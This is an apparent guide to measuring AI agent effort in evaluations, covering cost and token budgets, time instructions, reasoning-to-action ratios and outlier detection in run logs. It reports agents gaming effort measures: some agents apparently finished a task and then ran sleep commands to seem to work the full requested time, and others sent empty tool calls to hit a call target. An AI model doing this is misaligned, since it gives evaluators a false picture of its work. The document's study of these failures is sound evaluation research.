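A larger budget can even reverse a ranking. Zhang and colleagues compared their own system with three others on four large software projects, one of which was rewriting the version-control program Git in another programming language. On all four, their system trailed the strongest competitor at 175 million tokens and led at 700 million. Because a single run can cost thousands of dollars, they ran each system only once per project, so the size of each gap is uncertain. But the same reversal on all four projects is unlikely to be luck. The budget also affected the comparison when they varied the number of parallel agents working on a piece of processor code. At a quarter of the budget, the code from the larger groups took 337 more processor cycles than the code from the smallest group. By the end, the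 difference was at most 4 cycles.

On some tasks, the budget stops mattering early. On a popular geometry problem, packing 26 circles into a space, four methods scored within a few ten-billionths of each other by 5 million tokens. Using more tokens than that doesn't help determine which method is better. To find out whether a benchmark behaves like circle packing or like the software projects, an evaluator can score it at two budgets that are far apart.

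### Which measure of effort to publish

Kapoor and colleagues publish the dollar cost of every agent on their leaderboard. Their harness records the tokens used in each model call and applies a price list, so anyone can see what a given accuracy costs. The average cost of one evaluation ranged from $13 for ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, to $452 for Online Mind2Web. Cost depends on the scaffold as well as the model. On Online Mind2Web, one combination of model and scaffold cost $171 and another cost $1,577, though their accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

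Reporting cost in dollars favors agents with low prices, and prices can change without any change in the agent. The price of OpenAI's o3, for example, fell by 80% after its release. When Kapoor and colleagues counted tokens, Claude Opus 4.1 was among the most efficient models on three of eight benchmarks, but when they counted dollars, it was among them on only one. Their cost figures also leave out caching discounts for one of the coding scaffolds, which makes it look more expensive than it was. They don't rank agents by speed because running hundreds of tasks in parallel caused delays that would have distorted the times.

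ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games, compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number that humans need. This rewards an agent for working out a game's rules in few attempts and penalises one that presses buttons until something works. The measure doesn't count thinking between actions, so an agent that uses a million tokens to choose each move can look as efficient as one that uses a hundred. The score also depends heavily on the formula. If people need 50 actions and an agent needs 200, a plain ratio gives the agent 25%, but squaring the ratio would give it about 6%.

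For long research runs, Zhang and colleagues report cumulative tokens, each system's best result at a quarter of the budget and at the full budget, and the number of tokens it needed to match the strongest competitor's final result. On one processor-code task, their system matched that result with 93% fewer tokens. This measure favors scaffolds that keep each agent's history short, as theirs does. With caching, the saving in money would probably be smaller than the saving in tokens.

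If a table has room for only one of these figures, it should be the one that measures what the reader will have to pay for.

### Comparing cost and accuracy

When evaluators compare agents on both cost and accuracy, there is often no single best agent. They look for the cost-accuracy frontier, the set of agents with the best accuracy available for their cost. These three agents ran on the leaderboard's 33 AssistantBench questions, and the last column divides each agent's total cost by the number of questions on which it earned full marks.

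| Model | Accuracy | Total cost | Cost per full mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.6% | $2.18 | $2.54 |
| o4-mini, low effort | 28.1% | $9.22 | $0.99 |
| o3, medium effort | 38.8% | $15.15 | $1.18 |

The o4-mini and o3 models are on the cost-accuracy frontier. The best choice is o4-mini for a $10 budget and o3 for a $16 budget. GPT-5 is not on the frontier because it scored 35.2% for $41.69, making it less accurate and more expensive than o3.

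Gemini 2.0 Flash was the cheapest of the twelve models tested, so no other model beats it on both cost and score. Kapoor and colleagues still leave it off the frontier, because a user can mix agents or leave some questions unanswered. The same $2.18 spent on o4-mini would pay for about 24% of the questions, chosen at random, for an expected score of 6.6%. Low cost alone doesn't make an agent efficient, since an agent that gives up after one message costs almost nothing per run but is useless.

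Cost per full mark shows that Gemini is poor value here, but it can't replace the cost-score frontier. On OSWorld 2.0, a set of long desktop tasks, Aggarwal and colleagues report that Muse Spark 1.3 at minimal effort scored 34.0% at an estimated $0.39 per task, while GPT-6 Astra at high effort scored 75.0% at $7.39. Each full mark therefore cost $1.15 with Muse Spark and $9.85 with Astra. For a user who needs most of the tasks done, buying more Muse Spark runs would work only if the user could tell which runs succeeded and the agent could solve the remaining tasks on another attempt.

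A price change can move an agent on or off the frontier. At its launch price, o3 would have cost about $76 on AssistantBench. GPT-5 would then have joined the frontier, because no mixture of o4-mini and o3 would have matched its accuracy for $41.69.

Which agents are on the frontier also depends on whether effort is measured in time or money. On the original OSWorld tasks, Aggarwal and colleagues found that Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort matched Astra's best score of 91.6% in almost the same time, but cost $0.11 per task instead of $0.71. The fastest agents with scores near the top were Claude Opus 5 (87.6% in 86 seconds) and Astra at low effort (90.8% in 90 seconds). On OSWorld 2.0, only Astra configurations were on the time frontier. Gemini 3.8 Flash remained on the cost frontier but scored only 59.9%, so its result on the shorter tasks would have been a poor guide to the longer ones.

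### Asking an agent to work for a set time

An evaluator can also tell the agent how long to work. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, tested this on 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, including science questions, desktop work and automated research. They removed the benchmarks' own time limits and added one instruction to the prompt, such as to work for a full five minutes. Each agent attempted each task three times, with each requested time typically four times the previous one, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes. The longest request was 60 hours. A timer outside the agent's sandbox recorded how long each run took, and a hidden cut-off stopped any run that reached twice the longest request for that task.

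| Agent | Within 5% of the request | Typical factor by which it missed | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 2.86 | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 1.77 | 5.0 times |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 1.18 | 12.1 times |

Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, whatever the instruction said. It overran 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest. The requested time affected its runs more on open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve. On one optimisation problem, requests for 10, 40 and 150 minutes led to runs of 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes. The software around the model explains little of this. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko swapped the two coding tools on a smaller set of tasks, Fable still missed the requested time by a factor of about three, while Astra's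 typical miss rose from a factor of 1.10 to 1.34.

Even an agent that returns on time may not have worked for the whole period. Among 158 Astra runs whose transcripts the researchers reviewed and could classify, 14 appeared to finish the task and then use a sleep command to wait until the time was up. If a log records only the start and end of the run, those agents seem to have worked the full period. Logging the sleep command and the time of each tool call shows the gap.

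Telling an agent how long to work therefore doesn't replace a time limit in the harness, at least with these models. An evaluator who asked Fable and Astra to work for an hour each would often get very different amounts of work, so treating their scores as the result of equal effort would be misleading. But a strict cut-off at the requested time would have interrupted the 34% of Astra's runs that went more than 5% over, usually on the shortest requests and by a small margin. It seems better to set the hard limit somewhat later than the time given to the agent.

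### What to report

A score from long runs should come with four things:

- the limit, including what it counts, its value, and whether the agent knew about it
- the share of runs that hit it
- the median and spread of effort, separately for each outcome
- the score at several budgets.

Suppose 100 runs have a limit of 8 million cumulative tokens, which the prompt doesn't mention. The agent solves 50 tasks, submits a wrong answer on 20, and hits the limit on 30. The report could look like this:

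| Outcome | Runs | Median tokens | Middle half of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 50 | 1.5 million | 0.6–3.5 million |
| Wrong answer | 20 | 2.6 million | 1.2–4.9 million |
| Stopped by the limit | 30 | at least 8 million | at least 8 million |

| Budget | 1 million | 2 million | 4 million | 8 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |

The first table shows that 30 of the 50 failures might be due to the budget. The other 20 are not, because the agent stopped by itself with tokens left. A single median for all 100 runs would hide this difference. The second table suggests that the score was still rising when the limit stopped the remaining runs, so 50% is best read as the score at 8 million tokens. Extending the pattern to 16 million without running the test would be risky, because the next doubling may not add another ten points.

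The evaluator can get scores at smaller budgets without new runs by counting how many of the successful runs had finished by 1, 2 and 4 million tokens. For open-ended tasks, the harness has to save the best result at each of those points. This assumes that the agent would have behaved the same under a smaller limit, which is plausible when it doesn't know the limit. An agent like Astra, which adjusts its running time when told how long to work, might plan differently if it knew it had only 1 million tokens. In that case, each budget needs its own runs.

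Kapoor and colleagues ran most of their leaderboard evaluations only once because of the cost, so they couldn't put error bars on most scores. An evaluator with a fixed amount of money has to choose between repeating runs, adding tasks and raising limits. If the limit stops only a few runs, raising it can change the score very little, and the money is better spent on repeating runs. If it stops a third of them, as in the example, it is probably better to spend the money on a higher limit for a sample of the stopped tasks.

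## Measuring how much an agent reasons for each action

A reasoning-to-action ratio measures how much an agent reasons for each action it takes. It can distinguish between runs with the same token count, since one agent may write pages of reasoning before each command while another writes almost none. The ratio is simple to compute from the fields a harness already logs, but it is easy to misinterpret.

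### Four measures that can disagree

In the formulas below, *R* is the number of reasoning tokens in a run, *O* is the total number of output tokens, *C* is the number of tool calls, *M* is the number of messages from the model, and *K* is the number of those messages that contain at least one tool call. *G* is the time the model spends generating replies, and *E* is the time the tools spend executing.

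In two invented runs, each agent sends 100 messages, generates 60,000 output tokens and works for 60 minutes. In run A, 30,000 of the tokens are reasoning, and the agent makes 50 tool calls, one in every other message. Many of these calls write long program files or start slow tests, so the tools run for 40 minutes. In run B, 40,000 of the tokens are reasoning, and the agent makes 100 short tool calls in 80 of its messages. The tools run for only 20 minutes, but the provider is busy, so the replies take 40 minutes.

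| Measure | Formula | Run A | Run B | Leans more towards reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens per tool call | *R* / *C* | 600 | 400 | A |
| Reasoning share of output | *R* / *O* | 50% | 67% | B |
| Tool-call rate | *K* / *M* | 50% | 80% | A (lower rate) |
| Generating time against executing time | *G* / *E* | 0.5 | 2.0 | B |

The measures split evenly because each one is also affected by something other than reasoning. Long files lower the reasoning share, and a busy provider raises the time ratio. The tool-call rate, which the AI Security Institute has used on its cybersecurity transcripts, does not measure how much the agent wrote in each message.

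Reasoning tokens per tool call is usually the best measure to start with, since neither long files nor a busy provider affects it. But the ratio is undefined when the agent makes no calls. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* describes an agent that reasoned, wrongly, that an online document was inaccessible, then returned a disclaimer without searching. An evaluator who drops undefined ratios would lose that run, so *R* and *C* should stay in the table beside the ratio.

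The ratio also depends on whether tokens are divided by batches of actions or by single actions. In the desktop tests by Aggarwal and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort generated 269 and 94 tokens per batch, but 83 and 78 per action, counting all output.

An average can also hide when the reasoning happened. An average of 400 reasoning tokens per tool call over 100 calls may mean that the agent used 400 before every call, or 40,000 before the first and none afterwards. If the log records reasoning tokens for each model call, plotting them in order distinguishes the two cases.

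### What high and low values can mean

| What the agent may be doing | Ratio | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | High | Whether the next calls follow the plan |
| Stalling | High | Messages without a tool call |
| Changing its approach | High for a few steps | A failed test or an error just before |
| Working fluently | Low | Few errors and little repetition |
| Retrying blindly | Low | The same call again after the same error |
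| Reasoning somewhere else | Low | Long replies, code comments or notes |

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, give the most detailed account of what the reasoning consists of when the ratio is high. They ran Kimi-K3, a model whose full reasoning is visible, at four effort levels and had a language model sort the reasoning by purpose. With more effort, the share spent verifying results grew most on SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of SWE-bench, and the share spent looking things up grew most on customer-service tasks, neither of which looks like stalling.

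The judge also marked text that the agent could have done without. At maximum effort, Kimi-K3 wrote 6.6 times as many reasoning tokens per run as at low effort, and the judge considered 66% of them useful. To test such judgements, Zeng and colleagues deleted repetition and padding from the reasoning while the agent was still working. This removed 41% of the reasoning on SWE-bench Verified, and the share of tasks solved rose from 89.0% to 89.5%. On MCP-Atlas, a set of general tool-use tasks, it removed 46%, and the share solved fell from 65.0% to 62.3%. Deleting all the reasoning lowered the scores much more, to 73.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 56.0% on MCP-Atlas. Two runs can therefore contain much the same useful reasoning even when their reasoning-to-action ratios differ by a factor of about 1.7.

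An agent may also reason too much without the ratio rising. On the customer-service tasks, Kimi-K3 took about the same number of turns at every effort level, so extra reasoning made each step longer. On SWE-bench Verified, it also took more turns at higher effort, which increases the denominator. *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink* (2026), a study of agents on mathematics problems and general assistant tasks, associates over-reasoning with higher token use and more frequent tool calls. If both grow at the same rate, the ratio stays the same.

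Low values are at least as hard to interpret as high ones. In the desktop tests, Gemini 3 Flash Preview generated about 29 tokens per response at low effort, where it kept repeating failed actions, and 127 at medium effort, where it scored much higher. Across models, more tokens did not always mean a higher score. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91.6% with only 84 tokens per response, while GPT-5.6 Luna, called directly at low effort, scored 61.8% with 96. Very short reasoning before a correct answer can also be a sign of cheating.

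Reasoning token counts can miss reasoning that a model writes in its visible output. When Zeng and colleagues switched off Kimi-K3's reasoning, its replies and tool calls on two of the task sets contained about 12 times as many tokens as at low effort. More of that output interpreted tool results, work the model otherwise did in its reasoning. The ratio was therefore zero even though the model was still reasoning in its visible output. Agents can also reason in code comments, so it helps to report non-reasoning output tokens per tool call as well.

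### Overthinking as a judged score

Much of the discussion of the balance between reasoning and acting goes back to *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes a "reasoning-action dilemma" in which an agent can either act and get feedback or reason about what would probably happen if it acted. It defines overthinking as relying too heavily on reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback.

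"The Danger of Overthinking" tested 19 models on SWE-bench Verified in one scaffold. It gives the number of runs as 4,018 in the abstract and 3,908 in the results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each transcript, without being told whether the fix had worked, and scored it from 0 to 10. It looked for heavy planning without action, several actions sent at once after a setback, and agents that finished or gave up without checking. Four experts scored 20 of the runs by hand, and their scores correlated strongly with Claude's.

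This score doesn't use token counts. An agent that writes one sentence, declares the bug fixed and stops gets a 10, although it has hardly reasoned. If an agent keeps applying the same failed fix, it gets a 0 because it waits for feedback each time, and the scoring prompt includes the line "Stuck in a loop is good." For o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, the judge couldn't see any reasoning and had to base the score on the actions.

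The o1 results are also evidence against using a token ratio to measure overthinking. o1 had a higher average overthinking score at low effort (2.77) than at high effort (2.43), even though it used fewer reasoning tokens at low effort. The paper's text gives this difference as 35%, but the two averages are only 14% apart.

Models with higher overthinking scores fixed fewer bugs. Each additional point on the score was associated with a success rate about 7.9 percentage points lower among reasoning models and 15.9 percentage points lower among other models. But these comparisons are between models, and small models scored high on overthinking and are also worse at fixing bugs, so overthinking may not be what made them fail.

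A test within a single model is more convincing. Cuadron and colleagues ran o1 twice on each task at low effort and kept the run with the lower overthinking score. This raised the success rate from 21.0% to 27.3% and cost $800. One high-effort run per task reached 29.1% and cost $1,400. The score evidently predicts success somewhat, perhaps mostly because it penalises agents that stop without checking their work.

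The score also depends on the scaffold. When o1 at high effort could call tools through its built-in function-calling format instead of writing commands as text, its average score fell from 2.43 to 1.05 and its success rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7%. The researchers doubt that function calling explains the whole improvement, since it helped o1 much less on a separate benchmark of tool use. Still, some of the behavior that looked like a habit of the model probably came from a poor fit between the model and its tools.

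It is unclear whether newer models overthink in the same way, and the old scoring prompt wouldn't settle the question. It allows only one action per turn in a well-behaved run, so a judge following it would mark down GPT-6 Astra for batching its desktop actions, even though batching saves time.

### Does more reasoning effort help?

In the Holistic Agent Leaderboard paper, Kapoor and colleagues compared two reasoning effort settings for 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. The higher setting raised accuracy in 15 combinations and gave equal or lower accuracy in the other 21. They write in the abstract that higher effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, but the 21 include ties, so the figure doesn't establish that accuracy fell in most comparisons.

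The safest reading of the 36 comparisons is that more effort brought no reliable gain. If effort made no difference and ties were rare, about 18 would come out lower by chance, which is close to the 21 that did. Most results come from single runs, and on a 50-task benchmark a repeat can easily score several points higher or lower. The comparisons also share models and benchmarks, so they are not independent.

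The reasoning settings were also modest. Anthropic's models ran either without reasoning or with a budget of 4,096 reasoning tokens, the default for "high" in the software that connected them to the harness. OpenAI doesn't disclose the budgets behind its settings, so outsiders can't tell how much more o4-mini could reason at "high" than at "low".

Reasoning can do harm in particular runs. Besides the agent that gave up on a document it never looked for, *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes one that did a calculation in its reasoning and got it wrong, while the same agent without reasoning correctly used the code tool. Another became convinced of an answer and searched for confirmation, while the version without reasoning entered a neutral query and found the right answer at once. These examples don't show how often such failures happen. Reasoning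 may also cause failures by using up the token limit, since over-reasoning was associated with more exhausted limits in the study of over- and under-reasoning.

The pattern in newer models seems easier to explain. More effort seems to help until the model can do most of what it is capable of on a given set of tasks, and that point depends on the tasks. On the shorter desktop tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91.6% at both low and medium effort, though medium took twice as long. On the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, its score rose from 35.3% at low effort to 59.9% at medium, but high effort added only 0.2 points. Kimi-K3 improved from 69.7% at low effort to 78.4% at high, then stopped improving. Of the extra tokens it used between high and maximum effort, 81% went to tasks whose outcome didn't change and 12% to tasks that went from failure to success.

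### More reasoning or more interaction

*Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) argues that an agent can get new information about its environment by taking another action, but not by reasoning longer before it acts. It proposes training web agents to use tokens for more steps instead, so that they have room to explore, backtrack and change their plans.

Extra steps alone don't help much. *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs* (Kirgis, 2025) reports that, in the leaderboard's transcripts, five additional steps raised the probability of success by only 3%. Agents that managed to check a candidate solution were nearly twice as likely to succeed. Part of that difference may arise because solutions to easier tasks are also easier to check, but it suggests that how an agent uses its steps matters more than how many it gets.

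The wording of a prompt can change an agent's ratio of reasoning to action. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) found in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* that Claude models interacted more with their environment when the prompt set a target, such as at least 50 tool calls. With the same prompt, Gemini and Grok models often sent empty tool calls until they reached the number. A general instruction to use tools as much as possible worked better for them. Empty calls lower the reasoning-to-action ratio without adding any work, so an evaluator should exclude them from the count and be wary of the ratio whenever the prompt mentions a number of calls.

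More reasoning can also replace interaction. Gemini 3 Flash Preview needed far fewer steps at medium effort than at low effort. In the experiments with Kimi-K3, turning reasoning on at the low setting reduced total token use by 1.48 million and slightly improved the success rate. Gupta and colleagues describe a similar trade-off, in which agents that reason too little make redundant calls and explore superficially, while agents that reason too much start assuming things about the environment that they could have checked.

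### When the ratio is fair to compare

The number of reasoning tokens isn't always available. Of the models that Zeng and colleagues tested, Kimi-K3 exposes its full reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro returns a summary, and the Claude models return no reasoning. Suppose run B, with its 40,000 reasoning tokens and 100 tool calls, came from each kind of provider, and the summary was a tenth as long as the full reasoning. Counting reasoning tokens in the transcript would give 400 per call with the full reasoning, 40 with the summary and 0 with neither. If the provider doesn't report its own count of reasoning tokens, the evaluator can use total output tokens per tool call instead, which is 600 in all three cases if the provider's output figure includes the reasoning.

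Generation time per call is another substitute, since hidden reasoning still takes time. A busy provider, like run B's, can also increase it, so it is only useful for comparing runs made under similar load.

The scaffold can affect the measurement even more than the way a provider reports reasoning. Kimi-K3 produced more than four times as much reasoning in one coding tool as in another, with the same effort setting and tasks. Three of the five coding tools that Zeng and colleagues compared also started SWE-bench tasks in the wrong Python environment, which led to import errors and repeated retries. Those retries add tool calls that don't reflect how the model tends to work.

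Ratios are therefore directly comparable only between runs of one model in one scaffold, at one effort setting and on the same or very similar tasks. The runs should also be close together in time, because Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the model behind a name without notice. Under those conditions, a run with five times the usual ratio probably went differently from the others, but someone still has to read it to learn whether the agent was planning or stuck.

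Relative changes are safer to compare between models than raw token counts. From low to medium effort, tokens per response rose 4.4-fold for Gemini 3 Flash Preview and 2.2-fold for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A tokenizer that splits text more finely raises a model's counts by the same factor at both settings, so it doesn't affect these ratios. They still depend on what "low" and "medium" mean, which each provider decides for each model.

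## Finding runs that differ from the rest

An evaluator needs a baseline to tell that a run has five times the usual ratio of reasoning to action, or ten times the usual tokens. The baseline is a set of comparable runs whose spread shows how much variation to expect. Scoring a run against the baseline takes only simple arithmetic, but choosing the set is harder, and a poor choice can produce meaningless flags.

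### Choosing the runs to compare

The evaluator first groups runs that share a task, model, scaffold and limit, because typical token use can differ widely between models and scaffolds. In *Using Braintrust to eval agentic setups from large-scale Hugging Face data*, Wang (2026) analysed 1,781 public agent runs for Braintrust, a company that sells log-analysis software. On retail customer-service tasks in Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 350,000 tokens per run and GPT-4.1 about 10,000. In a mixed group made up mostly of GPT-4.1 runs, every ordinary Claude run would look extreme. On AppWorld, where an agent operates payment, email and music apps, Claude averaged 4.19 million tokens in Claude Code but 2.09 million in a plainer tool-calling scaffold.

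The evaluator next splits each group by outcome, because a success at a tenth of the usual length may be a shortcut, while a failure at that length may be a crash. If this leaves only a handful of runs with each outcome, it is better to calculate one baseline for the whole group and mark the outcomes on the plot. The plot should use a logarithmic scale, on which half and double the usual length are equally far from the middle. The evaluator then reads runs from both tails, plus a few from the middle to learn what an ordinary run looks like.

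Runs that were stopped by a limit belong in a separate list. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* notes that runs close to a limit can point to problems with the tools or the task design, but their lengths are all about the same, so ranking them by length is useless. They should still count towards the group's median length, with their lengths recorded as "at least the limit".

Ten runs per group is realistic. The cybersecurity example in *Seven simple steps* has ten attempts at each of 40 tasks. Many benchmarks have only one run per agent and task, so the evaluator has to estimate what to expect. If the median agent takes 40 steps on a task, and the agent being audited usually takes 1.5 times as many steps as the median, it should take about 60. A run of 240 steps is four times as long as expected. The estimate is rough because it assumes the factor of 1.5 holds for every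 task.

### Scoring ten runs of one task

Suppose ten runs of the same task used 0.2, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 12 million tokens. The runs that used 0.2 million and 12 million are easy to pick out by eye.

The ordinary z-score, which measures how many standard deviations a value lies from the mean, misses both. The mean is 2.06 and the standard deviation is 3.51, so the shortest run scores (0.2 − 2.06) / 3.51 = −0.5 and the longest scores (12 − 2.06) / 3.51 = 2.8. Neither reaches the common threshold of 3. The longest run pulls the mean up to almost twice the typical value and inflates the standard deviation even more. No run in a group of ten can reach 3, however long it is, because the highest possible z-score among *n* values is (*n* − 1) / √*n*, which is 2.85 for ten.

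A score based on medians avoids this, because one extreme value hardly moves a median:

1. Take the natural logarithm of each value. This gives −1.61, −0.22, −0.11, 0, 0, 0.10, 0.10, 0.18, 0.26 and 2.48.
2. Find the median, halfway between the fifth and sixth values. It is 0.048, which corresponds to 1.05 million tokens.
3. Find each run's distance from the median and sort the distances. They are 0.05 (four times), 0.13, 0.15, 0.21, 0.27, 1.66 and 2.44. Their own median, called the median absolute deviation, is 0.144.
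4. Multiply by 1.4826, which makes the result comparable to a standard deviation when values follow a bell curve. This gives 0.213.
5. Divide each run's distance by 0.213, with a minus sign for runs below the median.

The shortest run now scores about −8 and the longest about 11, while the other eight score between −1.3 and 1.0. A threshold of 3 flags any run below about 0.55 million tokens or above about 2 million. The logarithms matter mainly for the short run. Without them, the shortest run scores −3.8 and the longest 49, so the short run looks only mildly odd, although it used less than a fifth of the typical number of tokens.

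This score has weaknesses too. If the eight middle runs had all used between 1.00 and 1.02 million tokens, it would flag a run of 1.2 million, so it makes sense to also require a minimum difference, such as a factor of two. When more than half of the runs share one value, as often happens with error counts of zero, the median absolute deviation is zero and the score is undefined, so a fixed cut-off is better. If five runs use 0.5 million tokens and five use 5 million, the method flags none of them, though the two clusters are easy to see on the plot.

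### How length relates to success

Unusually long runs seem a natural place to look for failures. In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025) compared three coding agents on two versions of SWE-bench and found that failed runs were on average 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones. They suggest that stopping long runs early could save computation on "doomed attempts".

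Successful and failed runs overlap a lot in length, which the averages don't show. SWE-agent's longest run on SWE-bench Verified took 447 steps and succeeded, while its longest failure took 377. Another agent, Prometheus, failed on both its shortest run (11 steps) and its longest (715).

An iteration limit probably affected some of these figures. According to *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025), the OpenHands agent may take up to 100 iterations, each with a thought, an action and a result. Majgaonkar and colleagues count those three as separate steps, so 100 iterations would be about 300 steps. The longest OpenHands runs in their data took 295 to 297 steps, for both successes and failures on both benchmarks. If the limit stopped these runs, the average length of the failures is a lower bound on how long they would have run without it.

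Task difficulty is a bigger problem. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compares 9,374 runs in which 19 agents attempted the same 500 tasks. For every agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But when runs were compared within the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, successful runs were longer on average (44.0 steps versus 39.6) and on 263 of the tasks.

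Two invented agents show how both can be true.

| Agent | Easy task | Medium task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful agent | 40 steps, solved | 60 steps, solved | 80 steps, failed |
| Hasty agent | 30 steps, solved | 45 steps, failed | 60 steps, failed |

Each agent's failed runs are longer than its successful ones, because hard tasks take longer and more often end in failure. But on the medium task, the only one that one agent completed and the other failed, the successful agent worked longer.

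The second comparison doesn't prove that extra steps help either, since the agents that take more steps may also have better models. To separate the effect of length from the effects of difficulty and ability, an evaluator needs repeated runs of one agent on one task. Mehtiyev and Assunção had only one run of each agent on each task. The ten runs above meet this requirement, but they are too few to establish whether longer runs succeed more or less often on a task.

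The direction may also depend on the kind of task. Wang reports that failed coding and web-research runs used more tokens than successful ones (2.3 times as many in web research) because the agents thrashed. Failed customer-service runs used fewer because the agents gave up early. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The dataset, from a project called Exgentic, contains about 49,000 model calls from six benchmarks but no grades, so Wang had GPT-4.1 judge whether each run succeeded, or GPT-4o when GPT-4.1 was the agent. The judge could see code changes and test output for coding tasks, but not the final state of the customer database. It also passed all 138 of Claude's SWE-bench runs in Claude Code, a result Wang calls suspiciously perfect.

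Wang's own averages don't always follow the pattern:

| Model and task | Scaffold | Tokens per run | Judged success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, SWE-bench | Claude Code | 1.08 million | 94% |
| Kimi K2.5, SWE-bench | Plain tool calling | 0.55 million | 29% |
| GPT-4.1, telecom support | Plain tool calling | 0.07 million | 46% |
| GPT-4.1, telecom support | Claude Code | 0.09 million | 18% |

In the scaffold where it failed more often, Kimi used fewer tokens on the coding tasks, while GPT-4.1 used more on the telecom tasks. These are group averages, so they don't contradict Wang's claim about individual runs, but they show that the pattern in one setting may not hold in another.

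Wang's practical conclusion, that a single token cap suits some tasks and harms others, holds up better. In Claude Code, DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 2.07 million tokens on SWE-bench with a judged success rate of 96%. A cap of 2 million tokens would have interrupted many of those successful runs, but it would not have affected a customer-service run in which the agent gave up after three messages.

A run's length is ambiguous partly because it includes both the work the task requires and the work the agent creates for itself. Wang and colleagues point out in their study of failed runs that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. An evaluator who sees only the eighty can't tell whether the task required that many. A flag for unusual length should therefore cover both short and long runs, whether they succeeded or failed, and it shouldn't count as evidence of failure.

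### Cutting a run into windows

Two runs of nearly the same length can go very differently. Mehtiyev and Assunção describe two SWE-agent runs on a one-line bug in Django, a web framework. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the agent took 37 actions, made one edit to the source code and fixed the bug. With GPT-4, it took 36 actions, produced 28 syntax errors and failed. Total error counts distinguish these runs but don't show when the errors happened, so the evaluator divides each run into windows and counts the errors in each.

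In this invented run of 200 model messages, each window covers 40.

| Messages | Tool calls | Repeated identical calls | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | 38 | 1 | 2 |
| 41–80 | 37 | 2 | 3 |
| 81–120 | 39 | 26 | 28 |
| 121–160 | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| 161–200 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Whole run | 130 | 33 | 35 |

The totals are unremarkable, and would be the same for a run with 26 calls and 7 errors in every window, as an agent doing fiddly work might produce. The windows show that the agent worked normally for 80 messages, sent the same failing call repeatedly, and then nearly stopped calling tools. For the Vending-Bench run that ended with about 1,300 messages without a successful tool call, a table like this would have shown where the calls stopped.

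The harness can count identical calls by storing a short fingerprint of each call's tool and arguments. Some repetition is good practice, since a careful programmer runs the same test after every edit. A better count includes only repeats that return the same result with no edit in between.

Agents can also get stuck without repeating exactly the same actions. *SkillFlow* (2026) compares four runs of one SWE-bench task. The two failed runs kept searching and viewing files without a successful edit, while the two successful runs each made at least two edits, and one of them recovered from a formatting error. Four runs are too few to establish a general pattern, but *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) cites a similar finding by Bouzenia and Pradel that the failing agents they studied repeated cycles of actions without adapting.

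Action entropy detects this kind of circling. If *p* is the share of calls in a window that go to a particular tool, the entropy is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, summed over the tools. Forty calls spread evenly over four tools give 2 bits, and forty searches give 0, even if every query is different. Agents often read for a while before they edit, so a low value in one window is common, but one that lasts for several windows is worth investigating.

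Smaller windows locate a change more precisely but produce more chance flags. If 5% of calls normally fail, independently of each other, a window of 20 calls has three or more errors about 7.5% of the time. A 400-call run has 20 such windows, so on average one or two will reach three errors by chance. About three windows in 10,000 would have six or more errors by chance.

The first window may be especially informative for comparing agents, but it may help little in predicting which runs of one agent will fail. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that agents which made their first edit later solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.68 across the 19 agents), and that agents which spent more of their first ten steps editing solved fewer (−0.78). They suggest that a monitor could flag premature editing before a run wastes much computation. Their data make this doubtful for single runs, because each agent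 started in much the same way whatever the task. Claude 3 Opus edited at once, for example, while one Claude 4 Sonnet agent waited for nine or ten steps.

The trouble also often begins before the window where a metric changes. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues annotated with a language model, the fault typically entered 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the fault and its visible symptom was 67% of the run. A reader who starts at the burst of errors will usually have to work backwards to find the fault.

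### Learned anomaly detectors

The scoring method above scores one metric at a time. A learned detector can flag unusual combinations, such as a normal number of tokens spread over far too few calls. Solomon and colleagues built one for multi-agent systems as part of LumiMAS.

For each agent's part in a run, LumiMAS computes 35 numbers, including the total duration, the longest gap between iterations, tool failures, the number of different tools, tokens per model call, the ratio of input to output, action entropy and consecutive repeated actions. It feeds these in sequence to an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. Because the autoencoder is trained only on normal runs, it reconstructs unusual runs less accurately, and the size of the error is the anomaly score. A second autoencoder does the same with numerical representations of the agents'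 text, and a third combines the two.

Solomon and colleagues trained the detectors on more than 2,000 normal runs of each application and tested them on 200 more, half with a deliberately induced failure. These results are for agents using GPT-4o mini. Guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Failure | Caught by metrics | Normal runs flagged by metrics | Accuracy, metrics | Accuracy, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
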